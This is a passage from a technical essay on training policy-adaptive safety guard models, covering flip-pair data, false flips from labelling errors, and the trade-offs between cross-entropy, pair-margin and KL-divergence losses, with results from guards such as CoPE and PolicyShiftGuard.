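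Other edits keep the policy and change what happened, such as whether the user authorised the action, whether the agent refused or went ahead, or whether a tool call succeeded. Deleting the rifle post's sentence about licences is one such edit. These examples require the guard to read the record as well as the policy, which flip pairs alone do not ensure. They are not flip pairs themselves, because the content differs.

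The remaining edits change only how the policy is presented. They reorder the rules, rename their identifiers or add relevant rules that the agent did not break. The verdict must keep its meaning, but its text often has to change. Suppose the agent broke rule 2, "Do not email customer records outside the company." If that rule moves to fifth place and becomes "K9", the correct answer changes from "2" to "K9". If the agent broke two rules and they swap places, the answer must list them in the new order. Shuffling the rules but keeping the old answer would train the guard to name the wrong rule.

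Adding rules is riskier than shuffling them, because the agent may have broken an added rule without anyone noticing, which would make the label incomplete. Such oversights are easy to make when a policy has up to 100 rules, and Feng and colleagues report no human audit of the labels. AdaptiveSafety has 10,939 training examples and 1,000 test examples. All variants of one original are in the same split, so the test set contains no near-copies of training examples.

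Executable rules can also check this kind of data. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) starts from templates such as "Each [operation] must not exceed [limit]", fills in a tool and an amount, and attaches code that tests the condition. An agent that hasn't seen the policy then proposes a tool call, which the system carries out in a resettable environment. A language model labels the call, and the attached code judges it separately. The researchers discard every case the code can't decide.

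For test cases, a person also has to approve the language model's label. In a blind review of 100 test cases, reviewers agreed with the labels 98% of the time. The main training set uses the language model's labels without that human approval, so the 98% does not apply to it. Like CoPE's agreement requirement, the method also gives a guard few rules that call for interpretation, because its ten families of rules cover conditions a program can check, such as amount limits, time windows and dual approval.

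### False flips

A false flip is a pair with opposite labels whose correct verdicts are the same. Ambiguous policies are one cause. Suppose the hunting forum permits "properly licensed sales", and a reworded version, meant to express the same rule, permits "sales to buyers who hold any licence the law requires". A member advertises an air rifle, which requires no licence. A labeller might mark the ad as a violation under the first wording, because the ad doesn't mention a licence, and as allowed under the second. A guard trained on these labels learns to change its verdict when the phrasing changes, which is the fault that Weng and colleagues measured in safety judges. Binocular Labeling would catch this case, because it compares the labels from two wordings.

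Factual mistakes also produce false flips. For example, an ad for a padded rifle case, offered only to licence holders, is allowed on both sites because it doesn't offer a weapon. If the labelling model misidentifies the case as a rifle, the rules produce "violates" for the marketplace and "allowed" for the forum. The forum label is still correct, but the marketplace label is wrong, so the pair records a flip that shouldn't exist.

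Selecting pairs concentrates such errors. Suppose 50 of 1,000 ads offer rifles to licence holders, and the labelling model correctly identifies all 50 but also mislabels 10 harmless ads as such offers. It is right about 99% of the ads. But if researchers keep only the ads on which the two sites disagree, they get 60 pairs, and 10 of them, or 17%, are false. Overlooking a rifle offer does less damage to the pairs, because both sites then allow the ad and it drops out of the selection.

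The 95% from Song and colleagues' audit suggests the problem is milder in practice, because both test splits contain only examples selected for sensitivity to the policy. If the training labels had the same error rate and the errors were independent, about 186 of the 1,908 groups would contain at least one wrong label.

Category labels carry a similar risk. *Shieldstral* (2026) pairs the same text with a question about the category it violates, labelled "yes", and a question about a neighbouring category, labelled "no". It also adds "yes" examples for every broader category above the violated one. These extra labels are correct if the categories are properly nested, because anything in a subcategory also belongs to its parent. The "no" labels are less certain because a text can violate two neighbouring categories. If threats and harassment are neighbours, for example, the "no" is wrong for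 a message that is both.

A wrong label does more harm in a pair than on its own. Suppose the guard correctly gives the ad for the rifle case a log-odds of $-3$ under both policies. With ordinary cross-entropy, the wrong marketplace label pushes the marketplace score up, while the correctly labeled forum example has little effect. Given the same wrong label, a pair term rewards the guard for scoring the ad higher under the marketplace policy than under the forum policy. This term depends only on the difference between the two scores, so it pushes the marketplace score up and the already correct forum score down equally hard.

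The pair term also affects what the guard learns from the mistake. Split the guard's score into a part that depends only on the content and a part that depends on the policy as well:

$$s(x,p) = c(x) + d(x,p).$$

With cross-entropy, the guard can partly accommodate the wrong label by raising $c(x)$, which amounts to becoming more suspicious of rifle cases everywhere. In a pair term, $c(x)$ cancels:

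$$s(x,p^+) - s(x,p^-) = d(x,p^+) - d(x,p^-).$$

The guard can then reduce the loss only by changing $d$, the part the flip pairs are meant to train. It has to learn, wrongly, that the marketplace and the forum treat rifle cases differently, and the mistake may spread to holsters and gun safes.

Better label checking reduces the number of false flips. *BARRED*, a 2026 method for generating training data for custom policies, has several models debate each label, and in its ablation study this verification was critical for accurate labels. Labellers disagree most about content close to a policy's boundary, which is also where small edits to the policy produce real flips. Discarding every disputed example would be simpler than debating labels, but it would leave mostly pairs in which the two policies are far apart.

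## Classification loss and the pair margin

The simplest way to train on flip pairs is to keep the standard cross-entropy loss. Each row holds a policy, a piece of content and a verdict, and the guard learns each row separately. A pair term is worth adding to the loss only if this method falls short.

### Cross-entropy already rewards the flip

The rifle post violates the marketplace's policy $p^+$ and complies with the forum's policy $p^-$. Because $s$ is the log-odds, the guard's probability of "violates" is $\sigma(s)$, and the cross-entropy on the two rows adds up to

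$$L_{\text{CE}} = \log\bigl(1+e^{-s(x,p^+)}\bigr) + \log\bigl(1+e^{\,s(x,p^-)}\bigr).$$

The first part shrinks as the marketplace score rises, and the second shrinks as the forum score falls. No term in the formula depends on both scores, so a flexible enough model can lower both parts at once. The total approaches zero only if the guard blocks the post on the marketplace and allows it on the forum.

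The same holds when labellers sometimes disagree. If a share $\eta$ of them would call the post a violation under a given policy, the score that minimises the expected loss is $\log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$, which is positive when the majority says "violates" and negative when it says "allowed". A classifier that minimises the expected ordinary cross-entropy therefore already changes its verdict whenever the majority label changes between policies.

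A guard that ignores the policy cannot get near this optimum. It gives both rows of a flip pair the same score $c(x)$, so its loss on the pair is $\log(1+e^{-c}) + \log(1+e^{c})$. This is lowest at $c = 0$, where it equals $2\log 2 \approx 1.39$, or 0.69 per row, the same loss as assigning probability 1/2 to each verdict.

The average penalty for ignoring the policy depends on how much of the data consists of flip pairs. Suppose 1,000 rows include 50 flip pairs. A guard that ignores the policy can bring its loss close to zero on the other 900 rows, so its average over the whole set is only about 0.07. If every row belongs to a flip pair, the average is 0.69. This change in the data makes the incentive to read the policy about ten times stronger with the same loss function. In the first stage of training their image guard, PolicyShiftGuard, Song and colleagues used 3,000 rows, of which 2,000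 were cases where the verdict depends on the policy. In the second stage, all 3,816 rows were halves of flip pairs.

Training under a single policy provides no such incentive, and it may weaken an ability the general model already had. On SafeEditBench, the five-policy image test from *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Song and colleagues measured an F1 of 48.7% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model with no guard training. The six existing specialised guards they tested all scored lower, between 27.5% and 45.6%. The comparison is loose because the guards differ in size and design, but it suggests that safety training doesn't always help.

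Cross-entropy can also put too little weight on the verdict when a guard's answer is long, though not when it is a single token. If a guard writes 150 tokens of analysis and then a three-token verdict, only about 2% of the terms in an unweighted loss come from the verdict. Feng and colleagues therefore give verdict tokens extra weight in AdaGuard's supervised stage, while still training on the analysis.

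### CoPE's scores

CoPE is such a guard. Chakrabarti and colleagues started from Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, and trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights, to output 0 or 1. They describe no pair term and don't name the loss, though cross-entropy on that single token is the standard choice. ROOST, which documents CoPE for use in moderation software, puts the training set at about 60,000 labels.

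The test used both content and policy variants that the model had not seen in training. The table gives F1 in percent for the five harm areas with published results, plus Ethos, an outside hate speech benchmark.

| Harm area | CoPE | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 91 | 87 | 73 | 74 | 80 |
| Hate speech (Ethos) | 84 | 84 | 74 | 83 | 82 |
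| Toxicity | 90 | 75 | 49 | – | – |
| Sexual content | 89 | 82 | 64 | 60 | 85 |
| Self-harm | 88 | 88 | 70 | 73 | 78 |
| Harassment | 73 | 30 | 50 | – | 52 |

CoPE matched or beat GPT-4o, a far larger model, in every row. Its widest lead was on harassment, where it found 78% of the violations and 69% of what it flagged was a real violation. GPT-4o flagged nothing wrongly there but found only 17% of the violations. On Ethos, CoPE only tied GPT-4o. Two guards built for fixed harm categories also scored within two points of CoPE on Ethos, so that test can't show much about how well a model reads policies.

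The 2025 paper has no results table for drug sales or violent threats, although both were among its seven areas. Zentropi's 2026 model card reports F1 scores for the original CoPE of 68% on drugs and 76% on violence. The card uses a relabelled test set, on which the same model scores 81% on hate speech, down from 91%, and 95% on sexual content, up from 89%. Differences of a few points between models in the table above therefore mean little.

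None of these scores isolates the effect of contradictory labels. Isolating it would require a second model trained from the same base on the same content, with the same number of labels but only one policy for each item. The model card refers readers to the paper for ablation studies, but the paper contains none. The paper also doesn't report a score for Gemma 2 9B before CoPE's training, so even the total effect of that training is unknown.

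The nearest substitute is the successor model, CoPE-B, which Zentropi trained with the same general method and compared with its own untuned base. The average F1 over seven areas rose from 76% to 81%:

| Harm area | Untuned base | CoPE-B |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 65 | 80 |
| Violence | 63 | 75 |
| Self-harm | 84 | 93 |
| Harassment | 65 | 72 |
| Hate speech | 86 | 87 |
| Drugs | 81 | 76 |
| Sexual content | 87 | 81 |

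The largest gain is on toxicity, which the CoPE team defines unusually narrowly. GPT-5.4 found every violation of the toxicity policies, but only 41% of what it flagged was a violation, as one would expect if it applied the everyday meaning of the word. For CoPE-B, 76% was. CoPE-B may have learned to read definitions more closely, but it may also have learned this particular definition, because its training policies came from the same team and covered the same areas. The test policies were new texts, so CoPE-B can't have memorised their wording, but it could still have learned the team's concept of toxicity in training.

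F1 also doesn't show whether the guard gave opposite verdicts on the same post. PSS, the share of flip pairs with both verdicts right, would show this, but the CoPE results don't include it. Zentropi has promised a separate benchmark for how well a guard follows changed policies.

*SingGuard* (2026), from Ant Group's AI Security Lab, relabels content under edited rules on a much larger scale. Its corpus has about 2.5 million text samples and 600,000 multimodal ones. For part of it, the developers widened or narrowed a rule, added an exemption or changed the evidence it requires, then recomputed the label for the same content. Some edits leave the verdict unchanged, so an edit alone does not signal a new verdict. On a test with changing rules, the resulting guard was about 74% accurate, compared with 65% for the general model Qwen3-VL-8B. The developers also used reinforcement learning, and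 the 74% comes from a mode that checks the rules one by one in writing, so the relabelled data is only one of at least three possible causes of the gain.

### Deriving the pair margin

A pair term starts from what a correct flip implies. If $s(x,p^+) > 0$ and $s(x,p^-) < 0$, the gap between the two scores is positive:

$$\Delta = s(x,p^+) - s(x,p^-) > 0.$$

A tiny gap could vanish with a small change in the input, so it makes sense to ask for a gap of at least $m$, where $m$ is a positive number chosen in advance. The pair margin charges the guard for any shortfall and nothing otherwise:

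$$L_{\text{pair}} = \max\bigl(0,\; m - [\,s(x,p^+) - s(x,p^-)\,]\bigr).$$

With the score split as before into $s(x,p) = c(x) + d(x,p)$, the content part cancels:

$$L_{\text{pair}} = \max\bigl(0,\; m - [\,d(x,p^+) - d(x,p^-)\,]\bigr).$$

A guard that relies entirely on its content prior has a gap of zero and incurs the full loss of $m$, whether it blocks the rifle on both sites or allows it on both. Becoming stricter or more lenient about rifles in general cannot reduce this loss.

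Changing $c(x)$ alone can reduce the cross-entropy. Suppose the guard starts with a score of 3 on both sites. The derivative of the cross-entropy is about $-0.05$ for the marketplace score and $0.95$ for the forum score, so training mainly lowers the forum score. It can do this by lowering $c(x)$, which makes the guard more lenient about rifles everywhere. Once $c(x)$ reaches zero, the two rows' effects on it cancel, and the guard can reduce the loss further only by changing $d$. The pair margin's derivatives are equal and opposite from the first step, at $-1$ for the marketplace score and $1$ for the forum score. Both losses lead to the same flip, but how the guard gets there can matter because real training uses limited data and stops long before the optimum.

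This separation applies to the scores, but the same network parameters produce both $c$ and $d$, so a training step meant to change $d$ can also change $c$.

The cancellation has a price, because a term that cannot see $c(x)$ cannot tell whether either verdict is right. To make this exact, let $c$ be the midpoint of the two scores, so that $s(x,p^+) = c + \Delta/2$ and $s(x,p^-) = c - \Delta/2$. Both verdicts are correct exactly when

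$$\Delta > 2\,|c|.$$

The stronger the content prior, the wider the gap has to be. With $c = 3$ the guard needs a gap of more than 6, but a margin of $m = 4$ stops pushing at 4. Five possible guards show how the two losses differ on the rifle post:

| Guard | Marketplace score | Forum score | Correct verdicts | Cross-entropy | Pair margin, $m=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks on both sites | 3 | 3 | 1 of 2 | 3.10 | 4 |
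| Undecided on both | 0 | 0 | none | 1.39 | 4 |
| Wide gap, off centre | 5 | 1 | 1 of 2 | 1.32 | 0 |
| Narrow gap, centred | 1 | −1 | 2 of 2 | 0.63 | 2 |
| Wide gap, centred | 2 | −2 | 2 of 2 | 0.25 | 0 |

The guard with scores of 5 and 1 satisfies the pair margin but still blocks the rifle on the hunting forum. The guard with scores of 1 and −1 is penalized even though it gets both verdicts right. A pair term therefore has to be combined with a loss on each verdict. Cross-entropy works well for this because, for any fixed gap between the two scores, it is lowest when they are symmetric around zero.

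A large margin $m$ helps with content on which the guard has a strong prior, but it also requires near certainty about borderline cases. For a centred pair, $m = 4$ requires probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.12, and $m = 10$ requires 0.993 and 0.007. A smooth alternative, $\log(1+e^{m-\Delta})$, has no cut-off and keeps widening the gap slightly after it reaches $m$.

Pair training can also act on a model's internal representations instead of its verdict scores. *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?* (2026), which studies decisions under fixed rules, adapts one such method, PairCFR, for comparison. This method combines ordinary classification with a contrastive loss, which generally pulls together the representations of cases with the same decision and pushes the others apart. The original case and a version edited to change the decision appear in the same batch. The edit changes the facts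 of the case, not the rules, so it is more like deleting the licence sentence from the rifle post than moving the post to another site.

### The four terms of PolicyShiftGuard's loss

PolicyShiftGuard puts a pair term to use on images. Song and colleagues trained it from Qwen2.5-VL in two sizes, with three and seven billion parameters. The first stage is ordinary cross-entropy over 16 policies whose presentation varies at random. The second, which they call Boundary-Pair Policy Adaptation, uses the 1,908 flip pairs and minimises

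$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda_{\text{cat}} L_{\text{cat}} + \lambda_{\text{pair}} L_{\text{pair}} + \lambda_{\text{label}} L_{\text{label}},$$

where each $\lambda$ is a weight. The guard's answer is either "false" or "true" followed by the two-digit number of a violated risk category, and each term trains a different aspect of it:

- $L_{\text{CE}}$ is cross-entropy on the complete answer, separately for each prompt.
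- $L_{\text{label}}$ separates the correct opening word, "true" or "false", from the wrong one on each prompt.
- $L_{\text{cat}}$ stabilises the category number in answers that block the image.
- $L_{\text{pair}}$ rewards a higher "violates" score for the image under the blocking policy than under the permitting one.

Only the pair term compares two prompts, using a pairwise comparison of the kind derived above. This comparison doesn't check whether each verdict is correct, so the label term checks each one separately. For example, a guard that scores 5 under the forbidding policy and 1 under the permitting policy has the right order, but the label term still penalises it for answering "true" under the permitting policy. Cross-entropy penalises the same mistake, but it also has to train the rest of the answer.

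The loss includes a category term because each prompt covers seven risk categories. If a photo of a cannabis leaf violates only the drugs policy, a guard that answers "true" but gives the number for violence has the right verdict for the wrong reason. Training on the verdict alone would reward that answer. The category term applies only to the blocking half of a pair, because the permitting half has no category to name.

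The second stage is a single pass through the data, with 120 updates and a learning rate one tenth of the first stage's. It took 41 minutes for the larger model on four A100 GPUs.

### Removing the pair term

Song and colleagues also ran the second stage without $L_{\text{pair}}$. Removing the term lowered F1, averaged over the two splits of their benchmark, from 76.9% to 59.2% for the 7B model and from 66.7% to 56.1% for the 3B model. PSS also fell substantially.

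With the pair term, F1 is 17.7 points higher for the 7B model and 10.6 points higher for the 3B model, but much of each gap arises because second-stage training without the term lowers F1. After the first stage, the 7B model had an F1 of 72.9% and the 3B model 65.8%. Further training on flip pairs without the pair term lowered these scores by 13.7 and 9.7 points, while training with the complete loss raised them by 4.0 and 0.9 points.

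Song and colleagues conclude that extra data alone does not explain the gain, and the ablation supports this. It is less clear why 120 small updates of further training on mostly correct labels did so much damage. Cross-entropy on these pairs has the right optimum, so the damage must come from the path training took or from the mismatch between the second-stage data and the test. The updates may have shifted the guard's general leaning towards blocking or allowing. A wider gap would protect against this, because both verdicts stay correct as long as $\Delta > 2|c|$. The published results do not test this explanation.

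The weights seem to need little tuning. When Song and colleagues varied the weights of the category, pair and label terms on the 7B model, average F1 and PSS changed only mildly. Removing the pair term causes a 17.7-point drop, so most of its benefit must already be present at the smallest weight they tried. They did not remove the label or category term, so the contribution of each is unknown.

### Familiar and held-out policies

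The second stage looks less effective on PSS than in the ablation. In the table, familiar policies are from the Adaptive Split and held-out policies are from the Shift Split.

| Model | PSS, familiar policies (%) | PSS, held-out policies (%) | Average PSS (%) | Average F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, untrained | 9.5 | 0.0 | 4.8 | 20.6 |
| 7B, after stage 1 | 83.1 | 57.5 | 70.3 | 72.9 |
| 7B, after stage 2 | 73.8 | 70.4 | 72.1 | 76.9 |
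| 3B, untrained | 2.0 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 61.0 |
| 3B, after stage 1 | 76.2 | 52.2 | 64.2 | 65.8 |
| 3B, after stage 2 | 79.0 | 50.5 | 64.8 | 66.7 |

Nearly all the improvement came from the first stage, which uses cross-entropy and no pair term. It raised the 7B model's average PSS from 4.8% to 70.3%, and the second stage added 1.8 points. This fits the point that a classifier that fully minimizes cross-entropy already changes its verdict when the policy change requires it. After either stage, the 7B model scores well above Gemini 3 Flash's 50.6%.

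The second stage raised the 7B model's PSS on held-out policies from 57.5% to 70.4% but lowered it on familiar policies from 83.1% to 73.8%. An operator who writes new policies would welcome this tradeoff, since such a guard is meant to handle new policies. The 3B model instead gained 2.8 points on familiar policies and lost 1.7 on held-out ones.

Part of the 7B model's change looks like a general shift towards blocking. Exactly half the items in each split are violations, so the rates of missed violations and wrong blocks can be calculated from accuracy and F1. Between the first and second stages, the share of violations the 7B model caught under held-out policies rose from about 45% to 61%, and the share of permitted items it wrongly blocked rose from 11% to 21%. Under familiar policies, it went from catching 84% of violations to 90%, and from wrongly blocking about 8% of permitted items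 to 17%. Stricter verdicts helped under held-out policies because the first-stage guard had blocked far too little there, but under familiar policies it had been close to balanced. The 3B model's error rates hardly changed, and it still caught only about 36% of violations under held-out policies.

Such a general shift is a change in $c(x)$, which the pair term does not reward. The shift could come from the other three terms or from the parameters that $c$ and $d$ share, so the rise in held-out PSS does not by itself show that the guard learned to compare policies more closely.

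The averages also obscure poor results on the bank's identity-check policy, which permits only identity documents and bank cards. Under this policy, the finished 7B model was right on 15.3% of the privacy items and the 3B model on 10.7%, far behind Gemini 3 Flash. About 417 of the training pairs concern privacy, but their policies all list things to block, rather than blocking everything that isn't listed. The pairs seem to have taught the guard to check items against a list of prohibitions, which works for most policies but not this one. The 7B model did much better on held-out policies about trademarks and brands, where its accuracy was 80.5%, compared with 45.0% for its untrained base.

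The finished 7B model also beat its base model on two other image tests, with an F1 of 64.1% against 41.7% on UnSafeBench and 61.7% against 48.7% on SafeEditBench. These comparisons cover the complete training recipe, so they do not show how much the pair term contributed.

The study supports a narrow claim, that leaving the pair term out of the second stage seriously harms performance with this recipe and this data. The effect appears in both model sizes and is too large to be evaluation noise. Smaller differences, such as gains of 0.9 or 1.8 points or the two models' movements in opposite directions, could reflect chance in training, because Song and colleagues repeated the evaluation of each finished model but report no repeated training runs. They also used two sets of 100 examples to monitor training. Judging by their names, these sets come from the test splits, which could slightly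 inflate the held-out scores if the monitoring influenced which version of the model they kept.

Both models belong to the same family and judge images under structured English policies, and the same team made the benchmark and the training pairs. A text guard could behave differently because a post and a policy, unlike an image and a policy, are both text, and the post can repeat the policy's own words. CoPE's contradictory labels would be good for testing whether a pair margin helps on text. One could train the same base model on them several times with the margin and several times without, then score the results by PSS.

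## KL penalties that separate verdicts or hold them together

The pair margin compares a guard's two scores on a flip pair. KL divergence can compare the two verdict distributions instead, but "KL penalty" can refer to three different penalties, one of which can undo the effect of another.

### One formula, three uses

On a flip pair, a separation term pushes the verdicts apart:

$$L_{\text{sep}} = -D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(P_\theta(\cdot \mid x,p^+)\,\|\,P_\theta(\cdot \mid x,p^-)\bigr).$$

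Because of the minus sign, lowering this loss raises the divergence. The loss therefore rewards the guard for judging the rifle post differently on the marketplace and on the forum.

An invariance term does the reverse for two wordings of one policy. Let $\tilde p$ be a rewording of $p$ with the same meaning, such as "Members may not put weapons up for sale" for "No offers of weapons". Then

$$L_{\text{inv}} = D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(\text{sg}[P_\theta(\cdot \mid x,p)]\,\|\,P_\theta(\cdot \mid x,\tilde p)\bigr).$$

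The symbol sg, for stop-gradient, marks the first distribution as fixed during training, so only the verdict under the rewording moves. *One Task, Many Interfaces* (2026) uses a similar term to train software agents to choose the equivalent tool when their interface changes. The agent's own choices under the standard interface are the reference, so the method needs no teacher model or extra labels.

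A reference term keeps the guard close to a frozen earlier copy, given the same policy and content:

$$L_{\text{ref}} = D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(P_\theta(\cdot \mid x,p)\,\|\,P_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x,p)\bigr).$$

DPO contains this KL penalty implicitly, and reinforcement learning often adds it explicitly. The penalty protects the guard's general abilities but can also preserve its content prior. Suppose the frozen copy gives the rifle post a 0.95 probability of "violates" under both policies, while the trained guard gives it 0.9 under the marketplace policy and 0.1 under the forum policy. The penalty is then 0.02 nats for the marketplace verdict and 2.38 nats for the forum verdict, which is the one that had to change. (A nat is the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms.)

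### No sense of direction, no upper limit

Maximising a KL divergence to teach flips has two defects. The table shows both for the rifle post, whose correct verdict is "violates" on the marketplace and "allowed" on the forum. The last two columns show alternatives to KL.

| P(violates), marketplace | P(violates), forum | Correct verdicts | KL divergence | Jensen–Shannon divergence | Difference in probability |
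|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 of 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 2 of 2 | 1.76 | 0.37 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | none | 1.76 | 0.37 | −0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.001 | 2 of 2 | 5.89 | 0.52 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | 0.000001 | 2 of 2 | 12.11 | 0.53 | 0.90 |

A guard with both verdicts backwards gets the same 1.76 nats as a guard with both right. To see why, write $a$ for the probability of "violates" under the blocking policy and $b$ for the probability under the permitting one. Adding the divergences in both directions gives

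$$D_{\text{KL}}(P^+\|P^-) + D_{\text{KL}}(P^-\|P^+) = (a-b)\,\bigl[s(x,p^+) - s(x,p^-)\bigr].$$

The factor in square brackets is the gap $\Delta$ from the pair margin. It has the same sign as $a-b$, so the product is positive whichever policy gets the higher score. The pair margin uses $\Delta$ alone, so it keeps the sign.

This matters most at the start of training. If a guard ignores the policy, the divergence is at its minimum, where its gradient is zero, so the separation term has no effect. If a policy change shifts the guard's verdicts slightly in the wrong direction, the term makes that shift larger. For example, a forum policy that mentions firearms in every paragraph could make any post about rifles look slightly more suspicious to the guard.

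The other defect is that the divergence has no maximum. With the marketplace probability fixed at 0.9, each tenfold cut in the forum probability adds about 2 nats. By contrast, cutting the forum probability from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers the cross-entropy on the forum verdict by only 0.095 nats, and the next tenfold cut lowers it by 0.009. The separation term therefore keeps rewarding certainty long after the verdict is settled, which leaves the operator with probabilities that are useless for setting a threshold.

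Lin, Zhang and Feng (2026), in *To Reason or to Fabricate*, raise the same objection for models that reason in writing. They wanted to push a model away from a hypothetical version of itself that recalls memorised answers and invents the reasoning afterwards. They rejected maximising the KL divergence between the two, the natural choice, because the model could drive it to infinity by producing text that the other version would almost never write. Estimates of the divergence also get noisier as the text gets longer, because they add up a log-probability difference for every token. This noise doesn't arise for a guard that answers with one token, because two probabilities are enough to compute the divergence exactly.

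### Repairing the separation term

Adding cross-entropy on both correct verdicts makes the loss favor the correct arrangement over the reversed one. If the two scores are $t$ and $-t$, the correct arrangement's cross-entropy is lower by $2t$, which is 4.39 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. But if the weight $\lambda$ on the divergence exceeds 2, a confident guard with both verdicts backwards can lower its total loss by becoming even more certain, because each unit increase in $t$ raises the summed cross-entropy by about $2$ and the reward for separation by about $\lambda$.

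Unlike cross-entropy, a cap on the reward for divergence removes the incentive for extreme certainty when the verdicts are right. The loss $\max(0, \kappa - D_{\text{KL}})$ stops rewarding further separation once the divergence reaches a chosen value $\kappa$. It still needs the label term to specify which verdict is correct under each policy.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence has a built-in limit. It is the average KL divergence of the two distributions from their midpoint, and it cannot exceed $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CV-OPD*, combine it with a margin to train models that answer questions about images. One copy of the model sees the part of the image that contains the answer, and another sees an unrelated part. If $d^+$ and $d^-$ are the trained model's divergences from these two copies, the loss is

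$$\max(0,\; \mu + d^+ - d^-), \qquad 0 < \mu < \log 2.$$

The term pushes the model in the direction set by the well-informed copy and stops at the margin $\mu$. Adding it raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 75.9% to 76.9%. Accuracy reached 78.2% when a gate limited the term to tokens where the model's predictions differed from the well-informed copy's by more than average.

A bounded divergence may still need a rule for switching it off. *Anti-Self-Distillation for Reasoning RL via Pointwise Mutual Information* (2026) also maximises a Jensen–Shannon divergence, between a model and a better-informed teacher. Maximising a divergence has no natural end point, unlike minimising one, which ends when the distributions match. The method therefore turns the term off when the teacher becomes nearly certain of every token, because the divergence then mostly reflects tiny probabilities at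 the limit of numerical precision.

Lin and colleagues replaced the KL divergence with a different bounded quantity. Pinsker's inequality states that

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) \ge 2\,D_{\text{TV}}(P,Q)^2,$$

where $D_{\text{TV}}$, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to any event. It never exceeds 1. It also equals the largest gap in average score that any scoring rule between 0 and 1 can produce between samples from $P$ and samples from $Q$. Lin and colleagues used a language model as the scoring rule. It compares an ordinary solution with one written after the model had seen the answer, and rewards the ordinary solution for winning. For a seven-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on mathematics and general reasoning was 55.5%, against 54.0% for standard reinforcement learning. They did not train a version with the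 raw KL divergence, so the result supports the replacement without measuring how harmful the original would have been.

The same idea is very simple for a guard with two verdicts. The total variation distance is $|a-b|$, which still ignores direction. But if the scoring rule is fixed in advance as 1 for "violates" and 0 for "allowed", the result is the signed gap $a-b$, shown in the last column of the table. This gap is bounded and distinguishes the right direction from the wrong one. It works less well when the guard has a strong content prior. Near a probability of 0.95, a unit change in the logit moves the probability by only about 0.05, so the training signal is weak where it should be strongest. The pair margin gives the same gradient at every starting point until the logit gap reaches $m$.

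That leaves little reason to prefer a KL separation term for a guard, and no published guard model appears to maximise KL divergence between policies. PolicyShiftGuard comes closest, with its margin on scores. Feng and colleagues use labels and reinforcement learning, as does *SingGuard*.

### Rewarding a model for using the image

The closest tested example of maximising a KL divergence comes from image question answering. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) introduced a reinforcement-learning method called PAPO in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, where "policy" means the model being trained. They had examined 200 errors by a model trained in the usual way and attributed 67% of them to misreading the image. Rewarding correct answers did not specifically train the model to read images more carefully.

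PAPO supplies one by blacking out a random 60% or so of the image and comparing the probabilities of the same answer with the full and the damaged image. For a question $q$ and an image $I$, training maximises, in simplified form,

$$J = J_{\text{reward}} + \gamma D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_\theta^{\text{mask}}) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \eta_1 H[\pi_\theta] - \eta_2 H[\pi_\theta^{\text{mask}}].$$

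Here $\pi_\theta^{\text{mask}}$ is the same model given the damaged image, and $H$ is entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over possible tokens. The objective's separation and reference terms have opposite signs. $J_{\text{reward}}$ rewards correct answers, so PAPO does not rely on the divergence to determine which answers to favor.

On eight benchmarks, PAPO's average accuracy was between 4.4% and 17.5% higher than that of its baselines, in relative terms. Compared with GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, PAPO raised accuracy from 47.9% to 49.9% for the three-billion-parameter model and from 58.8% to 61.7% for the seven-billion-parameter model. The 17.5% gain was over a different baseline, DAPO, whose seven-billion-parameter run collapsed late in training. Adding only an entropy penalty raised DAPO's accuracy from 55.0% to 62.3%, and PAPO reached 63.2%,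 so most of the largest reported gain reflects steadier training. Removing the reference term from both GRPO and PAPO also narrowed the difference for the larger model (61.3% against 61.5%), although the smaller model still gained three points from PAPO.

The divergence needed a small weight. For the smaller model, accuracy rose steadily as $\gamma$ went from 0.005 to 0.02, then fell to 34.4% at 0.04. The larger model collapsed at 0.02 unless Wang, Guo and colleagues added the entropy terms. A collapsed model filled its reasoning with unrelated words and numbers, which can make the divergence large even if the model doesn't use the image.

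As a collapse developed, entropy rose with both the full and the damaged image, so PAPO penalises both. At a weight of 0.05, the two entropy terms kept the larger model stable and gave the best accuracy. They were too weak at 0.01, and they could not prevent the collapse at $\gamma = 0.04$. Penalising entropy only with the damaged image delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. A stronger reference penalty also prevented the collapse, but accuracy was 60.4% instead of 61.7%.

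These repairs would suit a guard that writes out its reasoning, since that reasoning could ramble in the same way. They are a poor fit for a guard that answers with one of two tokens. Such a guard would inflate the divergence by becoming too certain, which an entropy penalty would encourage, so a cap would be better.

KL is also more useful in PAPO's setting than for flip pairs, because nobody can state the correct answer to a question about a blacked-out image. PAPO can only train the model's answer to depend on what is missing. Each side of a flip pair has a correct verdict, so a loss can train the model on both verdicts directly.

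Wang, Guo and colleagues found that blacking out the entire image gave smaller gains and faster collapse. They suggest that doing so teaches the model to attend to an image whatever it contains. Comparing a full policy with an empty one could similarly teach a classifier to attend to a policy whatever rules it contains. In the deletion tests, DynaGuard already reacted more to whether it had any rules than to which ones.

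### Training guards on reworded content

Guard models provide direct evidence for the invariance term, but it concerns rewordings of the content. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) studied two sizes each of Llama Guard 3, Granite Guardian 3.1 and ShieldGemma. All six models sometimes changed their verdict on a chatbot response when it was only rephrased. In one example, a refusal to answer had a safety score of 0.98, but when rephrased as a refusal to "engage in unsafe conversations" it scored 0.41.

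Pinneri and Louizos had a language model write several versions of each response and discard those whose meaning seemed to have changed. The guard scored every version, and training pulled the scores $p_1, \dots, p_n$ towards a shared target $\hat p$:

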